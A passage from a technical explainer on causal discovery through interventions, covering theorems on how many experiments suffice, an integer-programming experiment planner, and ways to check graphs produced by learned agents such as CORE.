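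MCD and CORE have no such guarantee. More data doesn't necessarily improve a trained agent's graph. Neither agent can accept more samples than its episode allows, and an agent with a fixed number of steps can't be consistent in this sense.

### How many interventions are enough

Other theorems give the number of experiments enough to find the whole graph. Eberhardt and colleagues show that N − 1 experiments are enough for N > 2 variables if each experiment sets one variable. In the worst case, all N − 1 are necessary, even if the experimenter chooses each one after seeing the results of the last.

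The argument concerns what an experiment reveals about a pair of variables, A and B. If the experimenter sets A but not B, the result shows whether A directly causes B. If it doesn't, B may still cause A, because setting A hides that effect. If the experimenter sets neither, the result shows whether the two are connected, but usually not in which direction. Setting both reveals nothing about the pair. Each pair therefore needs either one experiment that sets only one of the two variables and another that sets neither, or one that sets A but not B and another that sets B but not A.

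With three variables, two experiments are enough, one setting X and the next setting Y. Together they test the direction between X and Y both ways. For X and Z, the first experiment tests direction and the second tests connection. For Y and Z, the first tests connection and the second tests direction.

Causal discovery takes fewer experiments when each can set several variables independently. For 16 variables, it takes 15 experiments if each sets one variable, seven if each sets up to four, and five if there is no limit. With no limit, N variables take log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down.

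Hyttinen and colleagues prove a related result for linear systems that may contain cycles and hidden common causes. The experiments identify every direct effect if, for each ordered pair of variables, at least one experiment sets the first and measures the second. In the worst case, this condition is also necessary. *Robust Causal Analysis of Linear Cyclic Systems With Hidden Confounders* (2024) describes how to combine all the experimental results into one set of linear equations, which standard methods can solve when the condition holds.

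For ten variables, the theorems give these numbers:

| Type of system | One variable per experiment | Any number per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles or hidden common causes, and independences that match the graph | 9 | 4 |
| Linear, with cycles and hidden common causes allowed | 10 | 5 |

The five experiments in the last row work because they form ten pairs, and the experimenter sets each variable in a different pair. For any two variables, some experiment therefore sets the first but not the second.

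CORE's main test needs ten interventions instead of nine because it has no noise. Without noise, nothing varies in an undisturbed system, so testing whether two variables are connected requires setting one of them. A variable with no causes stays at 0 until someone sets it, so its effects on other variables can't be observed before then.

Fewer experiments don't always mean fewer samples. Each experiment in the five-experiment plan sets four variables at once, and separating their effects takes at least four samples with different values. The plan therefore needs at least 20 samples, compared with ten for setting one variable at a time in a system without noise. The theorems count experiments and assume that each gives perfect information, whereas CORE's limit is 15 individual samples.

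Most graphs are also easier than the worst case, in which arrows connect every pair. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) analyses experiments on randomly chosen single variables. If the proportion of connected pairs stays constant as the number of variables d grows, the expected share of arrows with the wrong direction falls in proportion to 1/d. If the number of arrows grows only in proportion to d, making the graphs sparser, the share may not fall, but it varies less and less between graphs. These results assume that setting a variable produces a detectable change in the variables it affects. They suggest that on large, dense graphs, planning the experiments can improve only a little on choosing them at random, unless the aim is to find every arrow.

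### A planner based on integer programming

*From Observation to Orientation* (Elrefaey and Pan, 2025) presents a hand-designed method for choosing experiments. The method records what is known about each pair of variables. A pair may be completely unknown, connected in an unknown direction, left with only one possible arrow to confirm or rule out, or fully resolved.

Before each round, the planner solves an integer program, an optimisation problem in which every decision is a whole number. Each variable gets a 1 if the experiment will set it and a 0 if not. The program maximises the number of unresolved pairs that will get a useful test, subject to a budget and a limit on how many variables the experiment can set. After the experiment, the method updates its record and applies fixed rules to orient more edges, as Amirinezhad and colleagues do.

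In the undirected graph A–B–C–D–E from before, setting B, C or D tests two edges, so a planner that can set only one variable picks one of these three at random. C is the best choice, as the earlier table shows, but the planner doesn't favor it because it counts only the edges it tests directly. If the planner can set two variables, it picks B and D, which resolves all four edges in one experiment.

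Elrefaey and Pan tested the planner on random graphs with up to 256 variables and on nine standard networks. In every setting, the median number of rounds was no higher than with random choices. On a network of 109 variables where one variable has 106 connections, the planner saved more than 40 rounds in the median case because it reliably found that variable. On a network with 724 variables, it saved almost no rounds because observation alone had determined the direction of most edges.

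They prove that the method finishes after a finite number of rounds and returns the true graph, assuming every independence test gives the right answer. In the simulations, the planner also started from the correct equivalence class. They compared it only with random choices because they considered other adaptive methods too inflexible for a direct comparison. But the learned policy of Amirinezhad and colleagues starts from the same kind of graph and uses similar rules. Running both on the same graphs, with one variable per experiment, would show whether learning helps.

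The planner's main practical advantage over a frozen policy is that users can change the problem without retraining. They can add a cost for each variable, forbid certain combinations, or lower the budget halfway through, and the planner accounts for the new limits in the next round.

### What a learned procedure can offer instead of a proof

The simplest substitute for a proof is a large test on new systems from a stated generator. CORE's ten-variable test covered 1,000 graphs, with three systems for each. The errors had a standard deviation of 2.69, so even if the three systems for each graph count as a single result, the average error of 5.16 is accurate to within about 0.2. The three-variable test had only six graphs, so the true average error could plausibly be anywhere between 0 and 1.

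Unlike the proofs for PC and GES, such a test gives an error rate for the amount of data the agent will have. However, it applies only to systems like those in the generator, and the error rate is an average. Many of CORE's ten-variable graphs must have contained two or three errors, and many others seven or eight. A user would learn more from the share of graphs with more than an acceptable number of errors.

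A user can also check an individual graph against the data that the agent collected. In CORE's five-variable episode, the agent's final graph left 18.4 units of one reading unexplained in a system without noise. A program that fitted weights to the graph would have detected this and could have proposed the missing arrow. With noise, the program would need a statistical test, and it always has to assume something about the mechanisms. It also can't detect an arrow that none of the experiments would have revealed. But the check would give the user some reason to accept or reject a graph that otherwise has no measure of reliability.

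Another option is to let the policy choose experiments and leave the conclusions to rules proved correct. In the approach of Amirinezhad and colleagues, a bad policy wastes experiments but can't cause a wrong arrow, as long as the starting graph and the experimental results are right. Preventing the policy from setting the same variable twice would also limit the waste, because every undirected edge would be tested after at most N − 1 interventions. The policy would then keep the worst-case guarantee of a hand-designed method, whatever it had learned, and training would only have to make it faster on typical graphs.
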